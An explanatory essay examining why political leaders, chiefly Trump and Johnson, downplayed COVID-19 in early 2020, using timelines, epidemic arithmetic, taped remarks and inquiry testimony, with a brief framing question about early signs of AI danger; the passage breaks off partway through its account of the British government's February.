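# Why political leaders downplayed COVID-19 in early 2020, and whether they would discount early signs of AI danger

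## What was known about the virus in early 2020, and what counts as downplaying it?

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, which doctors first encountered in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. By late March 2020, governments in much of Europe had imposed lockdowns, closing schools and most shops and telling people to stay at home. In the weeks between, several heads of government assured the public that the virus was under control, or no worse than flu, while some of their own advisers warned of a catastrophe.

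Political scientists, economists and official inquiries have argued ever since about why leaders downplayed COVID-19 in early 2020. One explanation is that leaders feared for the stock market, the wider economy or their own re-election. A simpler one is that they misjudged the danger, as many scientists did. The answer matters outside epidemics because leaders may also see early, ambiguous signs of danger from artificial intelligence, and would have economic or political reasons not to act on them.

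### The public evidence, from December to March

A reassuring remark that was reasonable in mid-January could be indefensible by early March, so the dates matter. The table below follows the World Health Organization's chronology of its own response (WHO, 2020) for the international warnings and declarations. The Italian measures are in the Italian Civil Protection Department's *Chronology of main steps and legal acts taken by the Italian Government* (2020).

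| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office picks up a notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia" |
| 14 January 2020 | WHO relays a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus passes between people, but tells reporters that limited spread is possible |
| 21 January | WHO's regional office calls it "very clear" that at least some human-to-human transmission is happening |
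| 23 January | China begins to lock down Hubei, the province around Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 known cases and no deaths outside China |
| Early February | Japan quarantines the cruise ship Diamond Princess after an outbreak on board |
| 23 February | Italy seals off 11 towns in the north |
| 8–9 March | Italy restricts movement in Lombardy and 14 other provinces, then in the whole country |
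| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 12–16 March | Ireland, Poland, Spain, Austria and others follow Italy into lockdown |
| 16 March | The British government advises people to avoid social contact |
| 23 March | The British government announces a mandatory lockdown |

WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. The declaration came late partly because the experts disagreed. A week earlier, the 15-member committee that advises WHO's director-general on such declarations had split evenly, and several members complained that the rules let them choose only between "emergency" and "no emergency". The word "pandemic" was a description and triggered nothing new. When the director-general used it in a speech on 11 March, he said that it did not change the agency's assessment of the threat (WHO, 2020). More usefully, he also reported that known cases outside China had risen 13-fold in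 two weeks, which means they were doubling about every 3.8 days.

### What a week's delay costs

An epidemic grows exponentially when the number of cases grows by the same factor each day. If *N* people have the virus today and the number doubles every *d* days, *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) people will have it after *t* days. A country with 1,000 infections on 1 March and a doubling time of 3.5 days would see two doublings a week, reaching 4,000 infections on 8 March, 16,000 on 15 March and 64,000 on 22 March.

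Suppose a lockdown makes infections fall, and they fall at the same rate whenever it begins. If a government locks down on 15 March instead of 8 March, infections start falling from a peak four times as high. Hospital admissions and deaths are also roughly four times as high, and infections take longer to return to a low level.

The English epidemic was close to this textbook case. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day until 20 to 23 March, doubling roughly every 3.6 days. At that rate, cases grow 3.8-fold in a week, so acting a week earlier should have left about a quarter of the cases. The paper's simulations gave 74% fewer cases by 1 June and some 34,000 fewer deaths. It also estimated that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.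 If that is even roughly right, delay was a poor way to protect the economy, whatever leaders believed at the time.

Using a more detailed model, Knock and colleagues (2021) found a smaller benefit from locking down a week earlier. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, they estimated that it would have cut first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800. A week's delay adds far more deaths than locking down a week early prevents, because the extra week comes when the epidemic is at its largest.

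Heather Hallett's *Module 2 Report* (2025), the second report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, used this work to put the saving at 48%, or about 23,000 lives. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the British statistics watchdog, objected in a letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), that the report's executive summary had overstated the certainty of this figure. It also pointed out that the modellers had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that the wording was "too definitive" but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week too late. Arnold's team had also moved both sets of measures, so these numbers estimate the effect of delaying the whole response by a week, not just the lockdown.

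Governments also had to act before they could see whether their earlier measures were working. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) showed that new restrictions typically did not affect case figures for at least nine days, because people who had already caught the virus still had to fall ill, reach a hospital and get a test result. By the paper's measurements, cases in Europe were doubling about every three days, so a government that tried mild measures first could see cases grow eightfold before it knew whether those measures were enough.

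### Why the early counts looked so small

On Friday 21 February 2020, Italy had three known cases. By Sunday it had 150, according to The Week's *Coronavirus hits Italy as fears of global pandemic rise* (2020), and within a day or so six people had died. The count rose because Italian doctors had started looking for the virus, which can't have spread that fast over a weekend.

Early case counts reflected the amount of testing as much as the number of infections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2025) partly blames the slow response on limited testing and weak surveillance, which hid the spread from decision-makers. By 13 March 2020, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates.

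Deaths are harder to miss, but they come late. If one infected person in a hundred dies, three weeks after catching the virus, and infections double every 3.5 days, a country's first death means that about 100 people had the virus three weeks earlier. After six doublings, there would be 6,400. France had recorded 212 cases and four deaths by 4 March, and on these illustrative assumptions four deaths point to some 25,000 infections. Four deaths are far too few for a proper estimate, because an outbreak in a single nursing home could distort it, but the gap between 212 and 25,000 is too wide for chance to explain much of it.

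A leader who said in early March that the country had only a few hundred known cases was telling the truth, but listeners who took that number as a measure of the danger were badly misled.

### What was still open in February

Some of the optimism had real support. Three questions mattered most, and in February nobody could answer any of them with confidence.

One uncertainty was how deadly the disease was. Dividing known deaths by known cases gives a ratio that is too high when tests miss mild cases, and too low when many patients are still ill and some of them will die. The ratio was still misleading months later. In the English data that Arnold's team used, it was about 18% on 1 June counting only hospital deaths, and 29% counting all registered deaths. Both figures were far above the risk of death for an ordinary infected person, because the tests in those data went mostly to hospital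 patients and health workers.

Another unknown was whether people without symptoms could pass the virus on. On 4 February WHO staff said only that such people might shed virus and that finding out how often would take more detailed studies. The answer affected which measures could stop an epidemic. *R*₀ is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. To stop an epidemic, a country has to prevent a share 1 − 1/*R*₀ of transmission. As Pellis and colleagues explain, a virus with an *R*₀ of 4 requires a 75% cut, but isolating the sick can be enough if only people with symptoms spread it. A virus with an *R*₀ of 2 requires only a 50% cut, but if it spreads mostly before symptoms appear, a country without very fast contact tracing may have to confine people who feel well.

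The obvious precedent was SARS, the related coronavirus of 2003. Jeremy Farrar, who in 2020 ran the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, describes it in a memoir excerpted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). SARS hardly spread without symptoms, so isolating the sick ended it within six months, after 774 deaths. Bird flu broke out in Vietnam the next year, killed about 60% of the people who caught it, and "fizzled out" at around 100 cases. Farrar took these episodes as warnings, but a politician could as easily have taken them as a reason to expect that the new virus would pass too. *Chapter 1* of the British government's later technical report on the pandemic confirms that scientists at first relied on what they knew about related viruses, and learned only as data came in that the new one differed from SARS in spreading without symptoms.

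The last question was whether China would contain the virus. Hoping that it would was more reasonable than it looks now. New cases in Hubei peaked about two weeks after the lockdown there, and on 11 March WHO's director-general described the epidemics in China and South Korea as declining. But China's success could not protect countries where the virus was already spreading. On 24 February a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" to do what China had done.

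It was also unclear how fast the virus was spreading. Early papers, mostly using data from Wuhan, estimated that cases doubled every five to seven days, but Pellis's team later found that they doubled every three days in Europe. Over four weeks, cases grow 25-fold if they double every six days and more than 600-fold if they double every three. Someone who had read the best science available in February could therefore, in good faith, have underestimated the number of cases four weeks later by a factor of 25.

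Leaders could therefore easily have made honest mistakes about the virus in January and early February. Such mistakes quickly became less likely after the Italian outbreak, and by 11 March they were very unlikely.

### What counts as downplaying

Downplaying a threat here means publicly describing it as smaller than the speaker's own information or advice suggests, even if the speaker believes the description. Whether a statement counts depends on what the speaker had been told, not on what later turned out to be true. A minister who passed on a low estimate from the health ministry's scientists in January was wrong but was not downplaying the threat.

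This also avoids having to settle how dangerous the virus was, which some people still dispute. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that the British presentation of statistics tended to overplay the risk from the virus and underplay the risks of the response. They may be right, but that would not change whether a prime minister, on a given day in February, told the public less than the advisers had said in private.

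British ministers had a reasonable worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus. This was a planning figure for how bad things could plausibly get, so a minister was not downplaying the virus merely by predicting something milder, but was doing so if he or she spoke as if nothing like that scenario were possible.

The definition leaves belief open on purpose, because three different things can lie behind the same sentence:

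- **Knowing deception.** The leader believes the warning and tells the public otherwise.
- **Honest error.** The leader has the warning but misjudges it, perhaps because exponential growth is hard to picture or because the last few scares came to nothing, and would have misjudged it with nothing at stake.
- **Belief shaped by interest.** The leader believes the reassurance, but only because the alternative is so unwelcome. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

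The political scientist Adam Przeworski (2020), in *Government responses to COVID-19*, distinguishes "manipulation", where leaders deceive the public, from "illusion", where they believe what they say, and suggests a sign of each. Censorship points to manipulation, since a government that punishes people for publishing information presumably has something to hide. Leaders who kept shaking hands and holding meetings point to illusion, since people who are lying only to others don't usually put themselves in danger. But the second sign can't separate honest error from motivated belief, because both kinds of leader go on shaking hands. Telling those two apart requires checking whether leaders believed what suited their interests. Evidence of this would be that they accepted good news readily but demanded proof of bad news, or that officials with less to lose read the same papers and were more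 worried. Deception is the easiest to establish when the evidence exists, because a private remark that contradicts a public one from the same week is nearly conclusive.

### The incentives, and what would show them at work

Four incentives could have pushed leaders towards reassurance. In February 2020, all four would have led them to say much the same thing, so a calming speech does not show which one motivated it. The useful cases are those where the incentives would have led to different responses.

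Leaders who feared for the **stock market** had reason to worry about what they said, since a frank speech can send share prices down the same afternoon. If this fear led them to downplay the virus, they should have been most reassuring around the times the market fell, and records of private conversations should show them or their aides worrying about investors' reactions. Leaders who paid little attention to share prices should have been franker.

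Leaders who feared for the **economy** mainly feared the effects of measures against the virus, such as closed shops, cancelled flights and lost trade. This could make a leader slow to act even while speaking plainly. The fear was reasonable enough, since Farrar's memoir cites an estimate that SARS, which killed 774 people, cost about $40 billion. Evidence for this motive would be documents in which ministers weighed the cost of restrictions against the risk and delayed the restrictions, or longer delays in places with more to lose from closing.

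Elections influence leaders through retrospective voting, in which voters reward or punish incumbents for how things went under them. Przeworski argues that politicians also lie because they know voters prefer promises to bad news. If elections mattered, leaders who were about to face voters should have behaved differently from those who had just won or could not run again. *On the Manipulation of Information by Governments*, a study of 134 countries in 2020 and 2021, found that about half of governments misreported COVID-19 deaths, and that misreporting was higher in countries holding elections. It found little sign that governments exaggerated deaths. This evidence is limited, because misreporting deaths is different from giving an optimistic speech in February, and countries that hold elections also differ from others in many ways.

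The last incentive is to avoid **blame for a false alarm**, meaning an expensive precaution against a threat that turns out to be small. France's health ministry spent 1.5 billion euros on vaccines during the 2009 swine flu pandemic (Przeworski gives the year as 2008). Only 8% of the population got vaccinated, and critics accused the minister, Roselyne Bachelot-Narquin, of wasting the money. For this incentive to explain what leaders did in 2020, they or their advisers would need to have had such episodes in mind, and voters would need to punish politicians more for preparing for a disaster that never comes than for failing to prepare for one that does.

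## Did the stock market and the November election shape what Trump said?

Donald Trump, the American president, was up for re-election on 3 November 2020 and was campaigning on a strong economy. If fear for share prices or re-election made leaders downplay the virus, that should be easiest to see in his case. The record is also unusually good, because the journalist Bob Woodward taped his conversations with Trump and a congressional committee later questioned many of the officials involved.

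### Public statements and private warnings

The table compares Trump's public statements with what he said privately or what his advisers thought at the time. The taped remarks are from Rev's *Donald Trump & Bob Woodward Covid Conversation Transcript* (2020). Most of the warnings come from two newspaper investigations from April 2020: the New York Times's *He Could Have Seen What Was Coming*, by Lipton, Sanger and colleagues (2020), and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The U.S. was beset by denial and dysfunction as the coronavirus raged* (2020), a reprint of a Washington Post article based on 47 interviews.

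| Date | In public | In private, or among advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | "We have it totally under control" | Alex Azar, the health secretary, had telephoned about the virus on 18 January |
| 30 January | It will have "a very good ending for us" | Azar warns of a possible pandemic, and Trump calls this alarmist |
| 10 February | The virus may go away in April, with the heat | On 7 February Trump had told Woodward it was "deadly stuff" |
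| 24 February | "Very much under control" | A memo dated the day before says 1 to 2 million Americans could die |
| 26 February | It is like flu, and cases will soon be close to zero | Senior health officials have concluded that the country will need social distancing |
| 28 February | Democrats' criticism is a "new hoax" | Two days earlier, officials had found the first American infection with no link to travel |
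| 10 March | It will "go away. Just stay calm" | Some advisers have wanted a ban on travel from Europe for weeks |
| 19 March | A national emergency is in its seventh day | "I wanted to always play it down" |

The first statement is the weakest example of downplaying. Azar's call on 18 January was barely a warning, because Trump interrupted to complain about a ban on vaping products and Azar assured him that officials were watching the outbreak. The country had one known case on 22 January, and Nancy Messonnier, the head of respiratory diseases at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also thought the virus was unlikely to spread within the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily. Still, "totally" was too strong, because officials had found that first American case only the day before.

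Azar warned Trump plainly on 30 January, so his "very good ending" remark counts as downplaying. But Trump told Azar much the same thing on the phone as he told the crowd, which suggests that he didn't believe the warning.

Two memos by Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, described in Axios' *Navarro memos warning of mass coronavirus death circulated in January* (2020), are harder to interpret. In the first, dated 29 January, Navarro compared "aggressive containment" with doing nothing. He estimated that a ban on travel from China would cost $2.9 billion a month, or $34.6 billion over a year, while an uncontained pandemic could cost up to $5.7 trillion and kill 543,000 Americans. A ban probably couldn't have kept the virus out, since the virus had already reached some 15 countries. If it could have, even a 0.6% chance of that worst case would have justified the expense. In the second memo,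 dated 23 February and addressed to the president, Navarro raised the possible deaths to between 1 and 2 million and asked for at least $3 billion immediately.

Trump later said that he "didn't see" Navarro's memos (Axios, 2020), but Lipton and colleagues found that aides had told him about the first one at the time. He had some reason to discount them, though. Navarro was a trade specialist with a long-standing quarrel with China. One senior official who received the memos thought that the first was an attempt to draw attention to that quarrel and that the second had no basis for its projections.

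### What the Woodward tapes establish

On 7 February Trump told Woodward that the virus travelled through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus". He put the death rate at 5%, compared with 1% or less for flu. After Woodward released the recording in September, Trump's Democratic opponent, Joe Biden, used it in an advertisement to argue that "Trump knew all along".

Three days after that call, Trump turned from trade to the virus while speaking to governors. According to the White House transcript, he told them that "a lot of people" expected it to go away in April and that the country was "in great shape" with 11 or 12 cases. This does not quite contradict the tape, because a virus can be both deadly and seasonal. Trump seems to have gotten the idea from China's president, Xi Jinping, who he told the governors had been "very confident" about the effect of warm weather,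 according to Chinascope. He had been optimistic about China in private too, predicting in the call with Woodward that Xi would have the virus "in good shape".

The comparison with flu is a much clearer contradiction. Having told Woodward that the virus was several times deadlier, Trump told reporters on 26 February that it was like flu, as DW's *Trump on COVID-19* (2020) recounts. On 9 March he tweeted that flu kills tens of thousands of Americans a year and "nothing is shut down". At a rally in South Carolina on 28 February he contrasted flu's annual toll with the new virus, which had not yet killed anyone in the country as far as officials knew. (The "hoax" in that speech was the Democrats' criticism of his response. He said the next day that he had not meant the virus itself.)

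Trump could have changed his mind in those weeks, and some experts were becoming less sure of the death rate. In a New England Journal of Medicine editorial published on 28 February, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, Robert Redfield, the director of the CDC, and a colleague wrote that if many mild cases were going uncounted, the consequences might resemble those of a severe flu season. But Trump made the comparison to flu without any of their conditions.

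Trump came closest to a confession in the recording of 19 March. "I still like playing it down," he said, "because I don't want to create a panic." This shows that at least some of the understatement was deliberate. It is weaker evidence that it was deliberate from the beginning, because critics were by then accusing Trump of missing the danger, and he may have preferred to say that he had seen it and kept calm. Two days earlier he had told reporters that he "felt it was a pandemic long before it was called a pandemic".

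### The warning of 25 February

On 21 February the White House coronavirus task force rehearsed what it would do if the virus began to spread widely. Its members, including Azar, Fauci and Redfield, concluded that they would soon have to move from containment (keeping the virus out and isolating each case) to mitigation (slowing its spread by closing schools and keeping people apart). They prepared a plan for Trump to approve when he returned from India.

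Messonnier spoke before they could show it to him. In a telephone briefing on 25 February, she told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that the only question was when (CDC, 2020). She said disruption to everyday life "may be severe". She had told her children over breakfast to prepare for it, she said, and had called the local school superintendent to ask about plans for teaching online.

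Messonnier had already given similar warnings on 12 and 21 February, the second of which mentioned school and business closures, according to FactCheck.org's *Kudlow's Claim About COVID-19 Spread*. This time the tone was different. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Nancy Messonnier* (2021), she explained that she and the CDC's communications staff had made "a conscious effort to personalize the message" because earlier calls to prepare had not got through.

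Share prices were already falling. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, closed that week as follows.

| Day | Close | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21 February | 3,338 | −1.1% |
| Monday 24 February | 3,226 | −3.4% |
| Tuesday 25 February | 3,128 | −3.0% |
| Wednesday 26 February | 3,116 | −0.4% |
| Thursday 27 February | 2,979 | −4.4% |
| Friday 28 February | 2,954 | −0.8% |

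The S&P 500 lost 11.5% over the week, its worst weekly loss since the 2008 financial crisis. It had fallen on seven trading days in a row (Carew, 2020, *S&P falls for seventh day, suffers biggest weekly plunge since 2008 crisis*). Messonnier's briefing on Tuesday can explain at most part of that day's fall. The index lost more on Monday, after the weekend when Italy's outbreak became apparent, than it did on Tuesday. The largest fall came on Thursday, after two days of reassurance from the administration.

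Trump seems to have blamed her for much more than that. According to Lipton and colleagues, he fumed on the flight home from India as he watched the market drop. When he landed at about six in the morning on 26 February, he called Azar to complain that Messonnier had scared people unnecessarily. The Hill's *Trump threatened to fire CDC’s chief of respiratory diseases in February* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report that he had threatened to fire her.

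Testimony to Congress supports the reports of Trump's anger but gives less evidence of its cause. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-in-command, had the "impression" that the reaction was "quite volatile". Messonnier had heard that the president was unhappy but did not know why. She described a ten-minute call from Azar that left her upset, but a government lawyer stopped her from disclosing what Azar had said. She also testified that nobody had told her to tone down her language.

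### How "contained" became the message

Larry Kudlow, the president's chief economic adviser, told the business channel CNBC the same day that "we have contained this" and that containment was "pretty close to airtight". In May he defended the remark, saying it described the facts at the time, when the country had only a few dozen known cases, and was not a forecast.

Kudlow's description was close to the CDC's own. Messonnier had said in her briefing that containment had been "largely successful" and that the virus was not spreading in the community. In 2021 she told investigators that this had been the general feeling, given the data then available. But her next point in the briefing was that containment would fail. Kudlow gave the reassuring part and left out the warning, so viewers of a financial channel could easily have taken his description of the present as a prediction.

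Azar did something similar at a second briefing that afternoon, telling reporters that the disease was contained. A 2022 report by the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis says this briefing was an attempt to limit the damage from the first. That is plausible, since Schuchat testified that there was "nothing new to report". Messonnier, however, thought the second briefing gave broadly the same facts as the first, but without the urgency. And if Lipton and colleagues have the sequence right, Trump's angry call came the next morning. His officials may have reassured the public without being told to, either because they knew what he would want or because they agreed with him.

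On 26 February Trump replaced Azar with Vice-President Mike Pence as head of the task force. Major news outlets now needed approval from Pence's office to interview government experts about the virus. The CDC had held nine telephone briefings in January and eight in February. Messonnier gave about four more in the next week and a half, and then the briefings stopped until mid-June. Redfield told the subcommittee that "for a while, none of our briefings were approved".

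An interest in controlling the message explains three months without briefings from the CDC, the country's main public health agency, better than the alternatives do. A government might reasonably want one office to coordinate what it says in an emergency, and Trump was also displeased with Azar over other matters, including the failure to produce a working test. But these reasons would justify only checking the CDC's statements for consistency.

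### Evidence that markets and the election mattered

Trump himself linked the virus to the stock market when he tweeted on 24 February that the virus was "very much under control" and the stock market was "starting to look very good to me". The senior official who doubted Navarro's second memo told Axios that some staff worried the memo could "needlessly rattle markets". White House budget officials argued that asking Congress for a large sum when the country had few cases would look alarmist. Azar wanted more than $4 billion in early February, but the budget office cut his request to $2.5 billion. Congress approved $8 billion.

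There is good evidence that economic worries delayed at least one measure. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, wanted to restrict travel from Italy and other European countries, and Fauci supported him. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and others objected because of the effect on the economy, and Trump sided with them for more than a month. This does not show that Trump chose his public words for the same reason, though it would have been hard for him to warn that the virus was about to arrive from abroad while he was keeping the borders open.

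The most damaging claim about the market comes from a single anonymous source. The Irish Times' *His own worst enemy*, from May 2020, quotes a confidant of Trump who said Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, had argued that too much testing or too many ventilator orders "would spook the markets". The confidant said this advice worked better on Trump than the scientists' did, because "he thinks they always exaggerate". If the account is accurate, Trump's interest in calm markets and his disbelief of the scientists reinforced each other, as in motivated reasoning.

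Protecting the China trade deal is another possible motive. Trump signed it on 15 January, three days before Azar's first call (Slate, 2020). A week after the signing, a CNBC interviewer asked whether he trusted China to be open about the virus. He said he did, and went straight on to his relationship with Xi and "probably the biggest deal ever made" (The American Presidency Project, *Interview with Joe Kernen of CNBC's "Squawk Box" in Davos, Switzerland*, 2020). Lipton and colleagues describe the deal as central to the re-election campaign and report that economic advisers feared a tough line on China would ruin the deal. Trump went on praising Xi until mid-March.

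There is less direct evidence about the election than the accusations suggest. A CDC slide from 24 February contains the line "WH [White House] worries an outbreak could affect President's reelection", but Messonnier told the subcommittee's staff that the slide listed news stories the communications team had found. The line is therefore evidence of what journalists were writing rather than what the White House had told the CDC.

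After interviewing 19 senior officials and collecting more than 200,000 pages of documents, the subcommittee concluded that the administration had interfered with the CDC to serve Trump's "perceived political interests". Much of its strongest evidence concerns later months and involves Michael Caputo, a political ally whom Trump appointed in April to run communications at the health department, and an aide who edited a statement on the death toll in May to make it "more positive". Spectrum News' *House panel accuses Trump officials of repeatedly interfering with CDC during pandemic* (2022) reported that Caputo called the report partisan and complained that its release was timed to hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. The emails are good evidence of how officials treated bad news in May, but they can't establish what Trump was thinking in February.

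Olivia Troye, who worked for Pence on the task force, said in a September 2020 video for a group of anti-Trump Republicans that officials knew by mid-February that a pandemic was coming. She said Trump did not want to hear it because his biggest concern was the election. She was in a position to know, but she was also campaigning against Trump, and Pence dismissed her as a disgruntled former employee.

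Aides worried about markets, Trump was angry when shares fell, and his officials then took control of what scientists could say. But no document or recording from those weeks shows him saying that he would understate the danger to protect share prices or win the election, so we can only infer that he did. The inference is fairly strong for the market in the last week of February. It is weaker for the election, because there it depends mostly on assuming that he valued the market and the economy for the votes they would bring.

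### Evidence for other explanations

Trump said he played down the virus to prevent panic. Research on disasters gives little support to the idea that frank warnings cause panic, but he may have believed that they do. He did not tell Woodward whether he meant families emptying the supermarkets or investors selling their shares. His reported complaint that Messonnier had scared people fits either meaning.

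The limits on travel from China, which the government announced on 31 January, are better evidence in his favour. Mnuchin and the economic team opposed them because they might provoke Beijing and hurt the economy, but Trump overruled them. A president who cared only about the market and the trade deal would probably have listened to Mnuchin. Restricting entry to the country was also one of Trump's favourite policies, and the decision let him say that he had acted. It still shows that he would accept some economic cost in January to keep the virus out.

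Trump also heard reassurance from officials who weren't running for office. At a White House meeting in mid-February, Fauci and Redfield said they had so far seen no sign of worrying spread between people in the United States. They were wrong, largely because the CDC's test did not work and nobody could track the virus. Yet both men had briefed a group of governors on 9 February, and Larry Hogan, the Republican governor of Maryland, later said they were as worried then as they were in April. They probably distinguished, as Messonnier did, between a low immediate risk and a serious future one, and a listener who wanted good news could remember only the first.

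Democrats also offered reassurance. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited San Francisco's Chinatown on 24 February to encourage people to keep shopping and eating there, and Kudlow later cited the visit in his own defence. On 2 March Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, encouraged residents to go on with their lives and get out on the town. Neither had any reason to protect Trump's chances in November, but local businesses gave both an economic motive. Their behaviour is therefore stronger evidence against the election as a general explanation for downplaying the virus than against the economy as one.

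Trump's statements were so inconsistent that it is hard to find a settled belief behind them. On 6 March, during a visit to the CDC, he said he hadn't known that large numbers of people could die of flu. A month earlier, he had told Woodward that flu killed 25,000 to 30,000 Americans a year. He gained nothing obvious from contradicting himself. A person who conceals a firm private judgement usually takes more care to be consistent. Trump may have said whatever suited the conversation, in private as well as in public.

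### The senators' share sales

Some members of Congress appeared to profit from what they knew. On 13 February Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million in 33 transactions, about a week before prices began to fall. Kelly Loeffler and James Inhofe, both Republicans, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, also reported that they or their spouses had sold shares in the weeks after a private briefing for senators on 24 January.

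The Justice Department investigated all four and charged none of them. It closed the cases of Loeffler, Inhofe and Feinstein in May 2020 and Burr's in January 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces insider trading rules, ended its inquiry into Burr two years later without taking action. Burr said he had relied on public news reports from Asia. Loeffler said outside advisers had made the trades, and Feinstein and Inhofe said they had not attended the briefing.

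The sales reveal almost nothing about the president's motives. If Burr expected a crash, a well-informed politician could foresee one in mid-February, but Trump could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same information. In an article of 7 February, Burr and a fellow senator assured readers that the country was better prepared than ever. At a private lunch on 27 February, he compared the virus to the pandemic of 1918. Burr had already said he would not run again, so even a politician who did not face re-election could be more reassuring in public than in private.

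### Why the message changed in March

Trump was most reassuring in late February, as the stock market crashed. His claims became more frequent and more extreme that week, going from "under control" to predictions that cases would soon be close to zero and that the virus would disappear "like a miracle". This is what we would expect from a leader who feared for the market. But he had also been reassuring in January and early February, when share prices were near record highs, and he finally changed his tone when the market was doing far worse than in late February. On 16 March, when he asked Americans to avoid gatherings and admitted that the situation was "bad", the S&P 500 closed almost 30% below its February peak.

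By then Trump had already lost most of what reassuring the public could have protected. Confirmed cases had risen from 15 to 4,226 in under three weeks. Republican leaders were also reading a poll that suggested Trump's supporters were ignoring precautions because of what he and friendly broadcasters had told them. The pollster, Neil Newhouse, wrote that "denial is not likely to be a successful strategy for survival."

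That month Trump told a Republican ally in the Oval Office that the campaign no longer mattered, because his re-election would depend on his response to the virus. The Washington Post reported this second-hand, but it is one of the few accounts of Trump himself weighing the virus against the election, and he concluded that he should take the virus seriously. The same reasoning applied in February. An epidemic that doubled every few days would reach voters long before November, so a president who believed the warnings and wanted to win had good reason to act early. Playing the virus down made sense only if he doubted the forecasts or was thinking about the next day's share prices rather than the election.

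## Why did the British government lose February 2020?

Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, had far less reason than Trump to worry about voters. In December 2019 he had won the Conservatives a majority of 80 seats in the House of Commons, and did not have to face another general election until 2024. England was due to hold local elections in May 2020, but a prime minister can survive losing those. If Johnson was nearly as slow as Trump to take the virus seriously, fear of losing office can explain little of his delay.

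The British record is unusually full. The public inquiry obtained Cabinet minutes and thousands of private messages, and in December 2023 its lead counsel, Hugo Keith, questioned Johnson under oath. The transcript, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), is the best single source for what Johnson knew and when. The record has one large gap, because Johnson's old phone lost about 5,000 WhatsApp messages from between 30 January and June 2020. He said he had not removed any and thought the app had failed, though a technical report from his own solicitors suggested someone may have reset the phone. The surviving messages from those months therefore come from other people's phones.

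### What Johnson had heard by mid-February

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, raised the virus with Johnson around 7 January, and Johnson told him to "keep an eye on it". Hancock says he called him at least four times that month. Hancock chaired meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, on 24 and 29 January and on 5, 18 and 26 February. Johnson attended none of them. A prime minister doesn't have to chair COBR when one department is handling a problem, but five meetings in five weeks about a single virus should have caught his attention. Johnson told the inquiry that the virus was then a cloud "no bigger than a man's hand", and that around the end of January nobody was asking him about it at his weekly questions in Parliament.

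Some warnings never reached Boris Johnson. On 29 January Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, told COBR, the government's emergency committee, that either China would contain the virus or something like a pandemic would follow and affect Britain. The note in Johnson's papers the next evening was mostly about flying Britons home from Wuhan.

But Johnson chaired the Cabinet meeting of 31 January, where ministers heard that each infected person was infecting 2.5 to 3 others and that about 2% were dying. If 80% of the UK's 67 million people caught a virus that killed 2% of them, about a million would die. Ministers could reasonably hope that the 2% was too high, since tests were missing mild cases. Even so, they spent nearly all of the discussion on the situation abroad.

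Three days later, in a speech about free trade at Greenwich, Johnson warned that fear of the coronavirus might lead countries to put up barriers beyond what was medically rational, doing "unnecessary economic damage". WHO had advised against restrictions on trade and travel four days before the speech, so the warning is hard to call downplaying. But Johnson was already more worried about the reaction to the virus than about the virus, and he seems to have stayed that way for a month.

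On 4 February Whitty briefed Johnson in person. According to the health department's top civil servant and notes by Johnson's private secretary, Imran Shafi, Johnson doubted the possible death figures and pointed out that officials had also given high figures for swine flu and BSE ("mad cow disease", which people can catch from infected beef). Johnson told the inquiry he did not remember saying this but did remember the BSE scare and the "immense destruction" it caused in farming.

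Two days later Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, passed on a much blunter warning to a WhatsApp group that included Johnson. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told Cummings that the virus was probably out of control and would sweep the world. Cummings added that this would be a "major comms exercise". Another adviser, Ed Lister, agreed that communications were key, and Johnson replied, "Need to talk coronavirus comms at 9." In the messages that Keith read out, none of the three asked how to slow the virus.

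The Cabinet met the same day and agreed that the "central point to make" was that the government had a plan. Johnson understood the plan to be testing people as they arrived, isolating anyone infected and tracing their contacts. According to Keith, this system could not handle much more than 10 or 20 cases and 500 or 600 contacts. An outbreak that doubles twice a week grows from 20 cases to 80 in a week, so the plan could work only if hardly anyone brought the virus in. Johnson thought he learned of this limit much later, probably in March.

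On 14 February Johnson told the Cabinet that its public messages had struck the right balance between preparing people and "not causing unnecessary alarm". Summing up, he said the virus could have a large impact on the economy. Hugo Keith, counsel to the Covid-19 Inquiry, later asked him why he had not said that it would probably kill people. Johnson answered that he had not thought it would, but had expected to need costly measures against it, as with BSE.

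### The half-term gap

The Cabinet did not meet again until 25 February, after the school half-term holiday. Johnson spent much of the break at Chevening, a government country house. He strongly objected to any suggestion that he had been on holiday. He did return to Downing Street about three times and phone the presidents of China and the United States about the virus, but he received no daily update on it.

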